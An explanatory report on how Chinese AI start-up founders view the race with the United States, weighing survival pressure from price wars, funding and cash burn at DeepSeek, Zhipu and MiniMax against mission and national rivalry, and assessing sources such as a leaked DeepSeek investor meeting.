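# How Chinese AI founders see the race with the United States, and how far the pressure to survive shapes their outlook

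## Who the founders are, what "race" can mean, and how we know what they think

China's best-known AI models come from a handful of start-ups, none founded before 2019, and from the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Industry leaders in both countries put the best Chinese model only months behind the best American one, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap*. People in Washington and Silicon Valley commonly describe these companies as one side in a race. The founders describe their position in several ways, and much of what they say concerns money, chips and staff at home. It is therefore unclear how far they share the American idea of a race, and how far the need to keep their companies alive shapes their outlook.

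Some terms recur throughout. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or customers can use to build many products. Training and running one takes compute, meaning chips and computing time, and the best chips for this come mostly from the American company Nvidia. US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, which now belong to American labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several of the Chinese founders name it as their goal.

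Most of the Chinese labs release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. They can still charge for an API, which lets customers use the model on the company's own machines, at a price per token (a piece of text). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has accused Z.ai, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale, and that neither Z.ai nor Moonshot has commented.

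### The companies and the people

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, came to AI from finance. He co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 and spent its profits on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls took hold, according to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*. In 2023 he set up DeepSeek as the fund's AI arm, and the fund paid for most of its work until 2026. The company became famous in early 2025 with R1, which it presented as equal to rival American models at a fraction of their cost.

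Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who spun Zhipu, now called Z.ai, out of his laboratory in 2019. His former student Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, worked in the AI research teams of Google and Meta, and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3, which was the largest open-weight model in the world when it was released in July 2026. Yan Junjie, who trained at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded MiniMax, which is strong in video. Sing Tao Headline's *国产AI「四大天王」崛起* (2026) groups Liang, Yang, Tang and Yan as the heads of the four leading model start-ups.

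Kai-Fu Lee belongs to an older generation. He ran Google's business in China, founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures in 2009 and started the model company 01.AI in 2023. He has also spent far more time than the other four explaining Chinese AI to foreign readers, notably in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018).

Employed researchers, not founders, lead the model teams at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Among the better known are Lin Junyang, who for several years led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI, and Wu Yonghui, who went to ByteDance from Google. They can lose a budget or a job, but their companies pay for compute with income from shopping, games and advertising, so none of them has to find investors for the next training run. Their statements are good evidence about competition and technology but rather poor evidence about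 the fear of their company failing. Tang falls somewhere between these researchers and the founders. Herald Business' *China's AI 'big four'* describes him as co-founder and chief scientist, in charge of the technology.

DeepSeek's finances have changed faster than anyone else's. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that the company raised its first outside funding in mid-2026, more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). A second round in October brought in about 100 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion. By November DeepSeek's implied valuation was $86 billion, and Liang still held 67.4% of the shares, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*.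 Liang was therefore in quite different circumstances when he talked about money in 2024, and the same caution applies to older remarks by the other start-ups' founders.

| Company | Leading figure | Founded | Funding | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | 2023 | High-Flyer's profits; then about 150 billion yuan in two rounds in 2026, from The Decoder and The Straits Times | Open-weight language models, sold through an API |
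| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | 2023 | More than $5.5 billion in total by mid-2026, according to CNA | Kimi models: chatbot subscriptions and API |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist | 2019 | About $1.25 billion by mid-2025, according to Hindustan Times; Hong Kong listing in January 2026 | GLM models, mainly for businesses and developers |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | 2021 | Hong Kong listing in January 2026; market value 67 billion yuan that July, according to Sing Tao Headline | Text, speech, image and video models |
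| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, founder | 2023 | Private investors, Alibaba among them | Began with its own Yi models; later AI services for businesses |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Employed researchers | 1999 (parent) | Parent's income from shopping and cloud computing | Open-weight models that support its cloud business |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Employed researchers | 1998 (parent) | Parent's income from games, advertising and payments | Models for WeChat and its other products |
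| ByteDance (Doubao) | Employed researchers | 2012 (parent) | Parent's income from advertising | Consumer chatbot and cloud API |

### Four things that people call a race

Firms compete for customers, and Chinese firms can do this entirely among themselves. In September 2026 DeepSeek released a low-cost model, V4.1 Flash, and the share prices of MiniMax and Z.ai dropped. Market observers say such releases put other companies in the "DeepSeek death zone", where, The Straits Times explains, a competitor that can neither outperform DeepSeek nor undercut it will struggle to survive. Competition of this kind, in which everyone works harder or charges less and nobody gains, is called *neijuan* in Chinese, usually translated as "involution".

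Followers also try to catch up with the frontier. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would not match Fable, Anthropic's top model, until the first quarter of 2027, and Tang answered on X: "Won't take that long." The exchange, reported by Hindustan Times, was a disagreement about a date and doesn't prove national rivalry. A company can badly want to close a gap, for its reputation or its sales, without believing that doing so would decide anything for good.

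Governments are the main actors in a rivalry between states. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software, some Chinese officials compared it to a nuclear weapon for the AI era. Beijing knows that Washington can keep foreigners from using the top American models, and it supports domestic developers through a national fund and easier rules for listing shares. A founder may take the money, and even agree with the policy, while caring mostly about something else.

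The last sense is a rush to a finish line, where being first is decisive. In the usual version, a model becomes able to build its own successor, that successor builds a better one, and the lab or country that gets there first gains a lead nobody else can close. The American argument against slowing down relies heavily on this idea. Clear statements of it by Chinese founders are surprisingly hard to find. Tang came close in tone in a July 2026 memo to Z.ai's staff, quoted by CNA: "If we do not reach the summit, we have failed". But failing to reach the summit is different from reaching it second, and he doesn't mention rivals in that sentence. Liang expects self-improving models, yet ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* finds that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time".

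### What it would mean for survival pressure to dominate

Survival pressure is the threat that a company will be unable to pay for its next model, keep its staff or keep its users. It differs from the wish for profit, since a company in no danger may still want to charge more. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司* reports that Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek does not set its prices to earn as much as it can, but that it is ultimately a company and has to think about how to survive.

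Fear for the nation is also separate from fear for the company, and one can rise as the other falls. If Washington cuts China off from the best American models, Chinese officials have reason to worry, but a Chinese lab gains customers with no alternative and a government more willing to fund it. Much of what looks like patriotic urgency may therefore ease the pressure on an individual company. Founders may also have a mission, which here means a purpose they give for the work other than the company's income or survival. Examples are reaching AGI or, in Liang's phrase from 2024, turning China from a beneficiary of technology into a contributor.

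We can test in three ways whether survival pressure outweighs these other motives. One is to look at what founders raise unprompted. If they bring up cash, departing staff and competitors' prices before anyone asks, the worry is probably real. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that they aren't worried, because founders who are raising money have good reason not to dwell on the chance of running out of it.

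Another test is which motive best predicts the founders' decisions, but a single decision often fits several motives. Lin William Cong, a finance professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that DeepSeek's aggressive pricing and Zhipu's business with companies are commercial acts, though subordinate to the research mission. He described open weights and low prices as a bet that the same strategy can lead to both AGI and a large market. If Cong is right, a price cut on its own is almost no evidence of which motive is stronger. Decisions are more useful as evidence when the motives would lead to different choices, for instance when a company turns down revenue it could easily have had, or drops a research programme to pursue a product.

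The third test is what founders give up when their motives conflict. DeepSeek refused outside capital for years and then accepted it "amid growing pressure from domestic competitors", in the words of a Reuters report in The Standard. The terms were unusual. According to The Decoder, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, and only the state's AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. DeepSeek thus gave up financial independence, but Liang kept most of his control. This test is the most informative because it shows what founders will sacrifice, but the size of each sacrifice needs checking. Yan has announced that he will take no pay from MiniMax until it reaches its AGI goal, but this is a small sacrifice for someone whose stake was worth about 14.4 billion yuan in July 2026, by Sing Tao Headline's estimate.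 The 4% of shares that he set aside for his team in the same letter is a much larger gift.

A company might pass one test and fail another, or pass a test in 2024 and fail it in 2026 after its bank balance has changed.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A founder's audience matters as much as what the founder said, and the press sometimes misreports it. Fortune (2026) described Liang's meeting with investors as a discussion "with staff". His statement that "we generally don't work overtime" was partly a selling point, because investors want to know whether the researchers will stay. It would be a stronger claim if he had made it to employees, who would know if it were false.

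Press interviews let a founder explain himself at length, but he chooses the outlet and usually the timing. Up to January 2025, Liang had given two, in 2023 and 2024, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to the Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, carried by Fidelity. The 2024 interview, by Lily Yu, covers the price war that DeepSeek set off, its hiring and its reasons for open source. Liang had no outside investors to please at the time, which makes the interview more credible. But he needed to recruit, and talk of hard research and original invention appeals to the people he wanted to hire.

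Panels at industry conferences are weaker evidence. Rivals and officials sit in the room, nobody presses a speaker for long, and courtesies take up part of the time. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* covers a World Internet Conference session in Wuzhen with founders from the "Six Little Dragons", the press's name for a group of Hangzhou companies. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, soon thanked Hangzhou for its support. He may well have been sincere, but a founder who felt no gratitude would have said much the same. Panels are more useful on the occasions when two labs openly disagree.

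At an investor meeting, the founder wants money, or at least wants to keep the confidence of people who have promised it, so optimism about the company is less credible. Admissions of weakness are more credible than usual because they work against that interest. The setting can also change how a single remark should be read. When Liang said the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed, ChinaTalk took this as an assurance to investors that he would manage their money soundly, and warned against reading it literally.

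Listing documents are the best source on cash, losses and dependence on a few customers, since a company that misstates these to a stock exchange faces legal consequences. They are close to useless on motives, because lawyers draft the passages on risk and strategy, and these read alike for every applicant. They also cover only some of the companies. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are still preparing to list. DeepSeek aims to list in Shanghai in early 2027, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Until then, its income is known mainly from what Liang tells investors and what they pass on, such as an annualised revenue of $1 billion in September 2026.

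Letters to staff, such as Tang's and Yan's in 2026, fall between private and public speech. Both reached the newspapers, and the head of a listed company has to expect that. Notes by foreign researchers or writers who have toured the labs are the only regular source on engineers who never give interviews. But the hosts decide whom a visitor meets, and the reader has to trust the visitor's memory and, often, an interpreter.

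Politics limits how much we can learn from founders' statements. A Chinese founder cannot safely criticise the Party or say in public that he doesn't care about national goals, so patriotic statements are weak evidence of what he believes, and their absence is not very informative either. Liang is particularly exposed because he sat among officials and the heads of state-owned conglomerates at a symposium on government policy in January 2025, and a state fund is now a voting shareholder in his company. The US government is listening too. It has so far held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, according to The Standard, but a careless sentence about chips could change that. Publishers also cut material. The Low Down, an English-language newsletter, called the transcript of Liang's investor meeting "more sensitive in some areas" and printed only selected questions and answers.

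Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media, as a comment in OODA Loop observes, so a few famous or talkative people come to represent the industry. On his personal website, Yang sums up his career in one sentence: "I am working on a startup." The people who do speak are not independent witnesses. Tang taught Yang, and Tang and Liang compared ideas in 2023, so agreement between them may reflect a shared circle as much as a shared situation. The sample also favors founders whose companies succeeded. In 2024 Yu counted seven large-model start-ups in China; by July 2026 newspapers were writing about a "big four". Founders who felt survival pressure most sharply are likely to be among those reporters no longer call.

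### The leaked DeepSeek meeting

The most informative single document is the text of an online meeting that Liang held on 20 May 2026 with investors in DeepSeek's first funding round, but it is also among the hardest to verify. News of the meeting got out well before the text did. On 18 June, *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) called the meeting "legendary", and *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors the month before. Late on 22 July, a Chinese outlet called elsewhere published 52 remarks gathered from several people and warned that some wording might differ slightly from the original. The remarks appear in ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). A PDF of the whole meeting spread that night, according to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

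The next morning the business site Huxiu printed the full text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). Huxiu warned in a note at the top that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript and an AI tool had tidied it, that the transcript did not separate the speakers, and that names, numbers and phrasing might be wrong. It also said that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text and that it had no recording to check the text against. That afternoon Li and Wen (2026) reported for the National Business Daily in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek had told them the meeting took place in May and the content was genuine. DeepSeek still had not confirmed the document, and Bloomberg had not verified it, when Feng (2026) wrote about it on 26 July in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. Sinocism carries a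 different version, a bilingual text that another company, Guiji Zhineng, compiled with light editing.

One garbled passage gives some idea of how reliable the transcript is. In Huxiu's text, Liang speaks of cutting the price of a model called "DDCP" to a quarter, and HK01 repeats the name as if it were a product. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 Pro model by 75% that spring and then made the discount permanent, so Liang almost certainly meant V4 Pro and the transcription software got the name wrong. It therefore seems reasonable to rely on the transcript for themes Liang repeats often, but to be wary of any argument that depends on a single figure or phrase.

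The missing speaker labels are a bigger problem for testing what founders raise unprompted. Li and Wen divide the 3 hours and 44 minutes into a talk of about two and a half hours and roughly an hour of questions, which helps. But even during the talk, Liang replies to a comment someone had typed on the screen about his profits being too high.

Nobody has established who leaked the text or why. Some Chinese commentators suspected investors of trying to attract interest in DeepSeek's second funding round, HK01 reports. If they were right, the leak initially backfired. DeepSeek suspended the round within days, partly because of Liang's frustration at the reports, according to people Bloomberg interviewed for The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder's alleged US-China AI comments go viral*. The most widely shared passages were about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips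 and China's lag behind the United States, which a founder worried about Beijing's reaction would be unlikely to publish. His frustration also weakly suggests that he meant his remarks only for the people in the room.

English translations can easily add or drop a zero from large sums of money, because Chinese counts them in units of 100 million. Readers can check a translation against the size of the first round, which was a little over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion.

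## Survival at home: price wars, crowded markets and the need for money

Liang was about to receive more than 50 billion yuan from investors when he told them in May 2026 that DeepSeek has to think about how to survive. Zhipu and MiniMax had much less money. Both listed in Hong Kong that January, so their accounts are public and show how real the danger was for a Chinese start-up, and how long each company could have carried on without new money.

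### How a model company can fail

A model company pays for training long before customers pay for the model, and the bill has grown every year. MiniMax's listing document puts its research and development costs at $10.6 million in 2022, $70.0 million in 2023 and $189.0 million in 2024, mainly for the cloud computing used in training. They reached $252.8 million in 2025, according to company results reprinted by Kosmo. Bu (2026) reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* that MiniMax spent $297 million in the first half of 2026 alone. Such a company can't save itself by training less, because competitors release a new generation of models every few months and customers compare them.

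Thorbecke writes in *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World* that Chinese state media count more than 1,500 models launched in the country. Kai-Fu Lee told Bloomberg in September 2026 that nearly 1,000 were competing, according to ifeng's summary of the interview. Most of these can't be serious rivals, but the market is crowded even at the top. In October 2025 the top twenty on OpenCompass, which ranks models by reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding, included models from ten Chinese developers and four American ones.

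Open weights make it even harder to charge much. Other companies can sell access to an open-weight model without having paid to train it, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running the model, which leaves little to pay for the next model. Liang told his investors that a developer that charges many times its costs will find other companies offering its own open model for less. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, conceded to Thorbecke that open source "is not enough to sustain a company".

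Customers can also leave easily. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Grace in *Virtual Fireside* that the leading models are within a few points of each other and "all plug in the same way", so competition pushes margins towards zero. Models installed on customers' own machines take more work to replace than those reached through an API. Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue from such installations in the first half of 2025, when its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) was 50%. A year later, 86.5% came from cloud services and the margin had fallen to 26.4%, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. Expensive computing probably accounts for some of that drop, but easy switching gives Zhipu little room to pass the expense on.

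Consumers are no easier to charge. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 1.8 million people paid for anything in that time. The company had also spent money to attract many of its users. In 2024 it spent $87.0 million on selling and distribution, against revenue of $30.5 million.

The internet companies face the same prices but have other income. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the search company Baidu can sell model access at a loss for years if it brings customers to their cloud services or keeps them in their apps. A start-up that matches their prices has to cover the loss with investors' money, and investors will provide it only while they expect the start-up's next model to be competitive. A start-up that releases one weak model can therefore lose its customers and its funding at about the same time.

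### The price war of May 2024

The best-documented price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2, an open-source model, at 1 yuan per million tokens. According to Yu, who interviewed Liang that July, that was about one-seventh the price of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu announced a price cut five days later. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed, and people in the industry began calling DeepSeek the "Pinduoduo of AI", after the discount shopping site.

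Liang corrected this order of events in the interview. He said Zhipu had cut the price of an entry-level product but kept charging high prices for its models comparable to V2. He regarded ByteDance as the first real follower because it cut its flagship model to DeepSeek's price, and the other large companies then felt they had to respond. If he was right, the start-up Zhipu protected its revenue while ByteDance, which had an enormous advertising business, gave revenue up.

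DeepSeek could charge a low price for V2 partly because the model cost little to run. A model has to keep a running memory of the text so far as it answers a user, and DeepSeek's engineers had shrunk this memory to between 5% and 13% of the usual size. They also used a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Liang said that a price of 1 yuan still left a small profit. He had not expected any of the large companies to match it, because their costs were much higher and they would lose money, but the contest "turned into the familiar subsidy-burning logic of the internet era".

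He said he had not meant to start the price war. "We just accidentally became a catfish," he told Yu, using a Chinese business term for a newcomer that stirs up sluggish competitors. By his account, DeepSeek simply added a modest margin to its costs and was very surprised that everyone else was so sensitive about price. He said selling cloud services was not its main goal, and when Yu asked about ByteDance, which evidently felt threatened, he replied that DeepSeek didn't really care.

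He had no outside investors and little need for API customers, so he had less reason than most founders to care about market share, which supports his account. But he had run a large hedge fund for years, and could have guessed that competitors would notice a product launched at a seventieth of the leading American price. Most likely, he chose a low price deliberately and misjudged the reaction. He did know what the reaction might do to others. He said that of the six other large-model start-ups, "two or three may survive", since all of them were burning money.

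DeepSeek, the start-up that began the price war, was the least exposed to it, and ByteDance, the first company to match its prices fully, was also in no danger. The pressure to survive fell on companies that had neither DeepSeek's low costs nor ByteDance's income.

### What a price cut does to revenue

Suppose a business customer uses 1 billion tokens a month. By Yu's comparison, Llama 3 70B cost about 7 yuan per million tokens in May 2024, so the customer would pay its supplier about 7,000 yuan a month at that price. If the supplier matched V2's price of 1 yuan, the customer would pay 1,000 yuan, and the supplier would have to sell about seven times as many tokens to recover its revenue.

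Recovering the profit is much harder. If running the model costs the supplier half a yuan per million tokens, its gross profit on this customer falls from 6,500 yuan to 500, so it must sell thirteen times as many tokens to earn the same profit. If running the model costs 2 yuan per million, a profit of 5,000 yuan becomes a loss of 1,000, and every extra token adds to the loss. (The prices are real, but the two running costs are illustrative.) A technical improvement at one company can therefore cause a financial emergency at another. A supplier with costs of 2 yuan must redesign its model, find money to cover the losses, or give up the customer.

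According to Li and Wen, Liang told investors that by May 2026 everyone could already afford the current price, and that cutting it further would add very little demand. DeepSeek had nevertheless cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% that spring. A competitor that matched the cut would have to sell four times as many tokens to keep the same revenue. If Liang is right about demand, it could do that only by taking customers from other companies.

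But demand can grow for reasons other than price. In the results MiniMax (2026) published in August, Yan said customers were using 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. The company credits the growth of its API business to more paying individuals and businesses, more API calls and the rapid adoption of its Token Plan. Revenue can also grow while average spending per customer falls. According to MiniMax's listing document, average spending per paying API customer fell from $14,813 in the first nine months of 2024 to $6,167 in the same months of 2025, but the number of such customers rose from about 400 to 2,500 and API revenue grew by 160%. MiniMax attributes the fall in average spending to the arrival of smaller customers. The figures don't show how much of it came from lower prices.

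### Involution and the campaign against it

Young Chinese people popularized the word *neijuan* (involution, literally "rolling inwards") to describe working longer hours for shrinking rewards, and the press now applies it to whole industries. Thorbecke gives the usual examples of electric cars, food delivery and solar panels, where scores of companies entered the market and undercut each other even at the expense of profit. Each company has a good reason to cut prices, because it gains customers if its rivals don't cut theirs and avoids losing customers if they do. Once they have all cut prices, each has about as many customers as before but earns less.

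Zhang defended the price cuts to Thorbecke in late 2025. He said they might look "not normal" abroad, but in China they were "part of a process", and prices would return to a more reasonable level as the industry matured. For that to happen, either some competitors must leave the market or the survivors' products must differ enough that customers stop choosing mainly on price. Zhang did not say which he expected. Thorbecke thinks a painful shake-out is inevitable, though she saw no sign that it was near.

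Lee argued in his Bloomberg interview that involution looks cruel but has produced a strong supply of open models, which developers around the world can download, alter and use. He compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, and the Chinese companies to the makers of cheaper Android phones. That is a fair point about users, and it may also hold for China's position in world markets, but it doesn't help a company that loses money on each sale.

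Beijing has been criticising this kind of competition, in AI as well as in manufacturing. China's top economic planning body promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI. Xi Jinping has asked whether every province needs to develop the same few things, including AI and computing power. Baidu's chief executive had already called the abundance of models a "significant waste of resources" in 2024.

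These warnings mainly concern duplicated investment and set no minimum price for tokens. The government also has a reason not to set one, because its AI Plus initiative of August 2025 aims to spread the use of AI across nearly the whole economy, and cheap models help with that. A year later, price cuts by Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were still adding to the competition facing Zhipu, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). The campaign may have discouraged some local governments from backing another model company, but it has not stopped the price war.

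### How long Zhipu and MiniMax could have lasted

Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. MiniMax listed under the Hong Kong exchange's rules for specialist technology companies because it could not meet the ordinary financial tests. Both companies were growing quickly, but their losses were several times their revenue.

| Period | Zhipu: revenue (million yuan) | Zhipu: net loss (million yuan) | MiniMax: revenue (US$ million) | MiniMax: net loss (US$ million) | MiniMax: adjusted loss (US$ million) |
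|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 143.7 | 0 | 73.7 | 12.2 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 788.0 | 3.5 | 269.2 | 89.1 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,958.0 | 30.5 | 465.2 | 244.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | about 2,400 | 30.4 | 402.2 | 138.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | about 2,070 | 116.6 | 358 | 293.0 |

Zhipu's figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the broker uSMART's summary of the company's prospectus, and its 2026 figures come from Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). The MiniMax figures come from the company's own documents and The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

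The net loss can be misleading, particularly for MiniMax. Before the listing, its investors held preferred shares that the company might have had to buy back, so accounting rules treated them as debt. As MiniMax became more valuable, the recorded debt grew, and the company had to count the increase as a loss even though it paid no money out. Such entries made up $313 million of its $512 million loss in the first nine months of 2025. The adjusted loss leaves them out and is much closer to what the company spent. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its net loss appeared to shrink.

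*China's AI firms tread treacherous path to profit* (Mak, 2026) puts Zhipu's expected cash burn at 327 million yuan a month, a rate at which its funds would have run out in just over two years without the Hong Kong share sale. The sale raised $552 million, or a little under 4 billion yuan, which covers about twelve more months at that rate and agrees with Mak's estimate of a little over three years in all. The forecast has held up well so far. Zhipu's adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was 1.96 billion yuan, almost exactly 327 million a month, although an adjusted loss leaves out some cash spending, such as equipment.

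MiniMax had $1,046.2 million available at the end of September 2025, including $39.4 million of unused bank credit, and expected to burn $27.9 million a month. At that rate, the money would last a little over 37 months, until late 2028. MiniMax then spent much faster. It began 2026 with $1,050.3 million, raised about $615 million in the listing and had $1,322.8 million left at the end of June. If it received no other large sums, it burned about $340 million in six months, or $57 million a month. Without the listing, the money it held in December would have lasted only 18 months at that rate, until mid-2027.

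Neither company was close to collapse when it listed, but MiniMax's experience shows how unreliable runway estimates are in this business. Its runway fell from three years to a year and a half because it decided to spend far more on training, as its competitors were doing. A founder with two years' money may reasonably feel that he has one model, or perhaps two, to prove that the company deserves more funding.

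Both companies went back to investors within months. MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) in July 2026, enough to cover nearly five years of spending at its early 2026 rate. In the same month Zhipu set out to sell about $4 billion of new shares, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI launches US4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). If it sold them all, the proceeds would cover nearly seven years of spending at 327 million yuan a month. Zhipu had also announced plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, which led Lee Shih Ta to describe the sector as "a frenzied dash for cash" in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.

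The description fits the speed of these sales, but a company can also hurry to sell shares because the price is high, whether or not it is in danger. Zhipu's market value rose by more than 800% after January, to a peak of $137 billion, before falling back as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other models raised the standard, according to Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期* (2026). The January listings are better evidence of need. Mak points out that investors would once have considered companies with such losses too young for the stock market. She says they listed because American investors had largely withdrawn from Chinese start-ups, while government funding was going to semiconductors and aerospace.

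More recent sales look better. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $1.6 billion at Zhipu and $800 million at MiniMax in August 2026. This measure multiplies a recent month's recurring sales by twelve, so Zhipu was earning nearly as much in a month as it had in the whole first half. Its first-half sales had fallen about 30% short of analysts' forecasts, so the growth came late.

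Even at the August sales rate, neither company's gross profit would cover its research spending. If Zhipu kept its gross margin of 26.4%, sales of $1.6 billion a year would leave about $420 million, or 2.8 billion yuan, against annual research spending of more than 4 billion yuan. MiniMax, with a margin of 17.9%, would have about $140 million against almost $600 million. The gap has narrowed very quickly and could close if sales keep growing, but not if research spending grows at the same pace. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expect Zhipu to make an adjusted profit by 2028. Until then it depends on investors, whose confidence it can lose within weeks.

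### Who left, who arrived, and whom the founders call rivals

The press called StepFun, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI and Baichuan China's six "AI tigers". Lee's 01.AI, which moved from its own Yi models to AI services for businesses, is the clearest case of a tiger leaving the contest to build the largest models. Newspapers did not include StepFun and Baichuan in their "big four" in July 2026, but this does not mean that either company had stopped training models.

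Lightyear exited earlier. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, started it in 2023 and merged it into Meituan the same year. Liang told Yu that he admired Wang for taking all the losses himself and letting the others withdraw unharmed.

It is harder to establish why these companies exited than that they did. Lightyear disappeared before the price war, so falling prices can't have ended it. 01.AI may have turned to services because its training costs were growing faster than its sales. It is equally plausible that the company was not in trouble and its founder simply thought services would be more profitable. In 2024, Liang predicted this kind of outcome, saying that some companies would go through "significant transformations" and that things of value would take on a different form. A start-up that loses this competition may stop training large models and build on somebody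 else's open weights, keeping its name and customers without ever going bankrupt.

In May 2026 Liang still thought far too many companies were developing foundation models. He told investors that the United States has perhaps three such developers, while China has so many that it scatters and to some extent wastes its resources. He said companies insist on training their own models because they believe the margins are very high, and he expected them to stop when they found otherwise. He thought two large companies and two small ones might be about enough, and that three or four competitors could already fight a proper price war. The forecast that most rivals would give up was welcome news to these investors, who were about to buy into one of the small companies, but he had predicted something similar in 2024, when he was not selling shares.

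So far the field has grown. In autumn 2026 three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry were developing large language models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, which compared this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all doing so at once. The three appear to be the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan. Their arrival contradicts Liang's forecast for now but fits his explanation of the crowding, since each must believe that owning a model is worth the cost. It is also bad news for the start-ups, because newcomers with profitable businesses elsewhere can keep going without quick returns.

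Yan has been the most explicit about whom he is competing with. He told TIME, in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, that "the battle really lies with the big tech giants," in China and abroad, rather than with the other tigers, and he called Liang a friend. He planned to offer services comparable to OpenAI's at about a tenth of the cost, because many people in South and Southeast Asia would never pay $200 a month for a chatbot.

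This choice of opponent is flattering to MiniMax, which had 0.3% of the world market in 2024 by the estimate in its own listing document. But it fits where the company does business. Customers outside mainland China provided 60.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax competes directly with American companies for them. Selling abroad also gives it some escape from the price war at home. Yan was describing a contest for customers, in which Tencent and OpenAI are both competitors. He said nothing in the article about reaching any goal before the United States.

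He also did not sound frightened. He said that being a sustainable business was "definitely very important" and would be easier for MiniMax because it spends much less than American companies on equipment and research. His calm is weak evidence, but he chose to talk about prices, costs and customers.

### Kai-Fu Lee's three corrections

Lee has put the commercial explanation most bluntly. In November 2026 he told *Fortune Daily* that Americans commonly misunderstand China's AI companies in three ways. *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes them.

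He said Chinese companies care more about building a profitable business than about reaching AGI first. "Chinese companies are born to make money. That's the primary purpose," he said. "It's not so much to win AGI or win the race." People had doubted that Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance would ever make a profit, he recalled, but the three became some of the country's largest companies. He accepted that the United States was far ahead in making breakthroughs.

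Lee also rejected the view that open weights are part of an organised government effort to compete with America. He argued that Chinese companies have venture investors just as American ones do, and that market competition has pushed them to publish their models. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. That shows that the state helps fund the industry, but not that it tells companies to publish their weights. Lee pointed especially to DeepSeek, but it had no venture investors when it published V2 and R1. Competition may well explain why DeepSeek's rivals opened their models afterwards, but it explains DeepSeek's own decision much less well, since Liang was under no pressure from investors and told Yu that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one.

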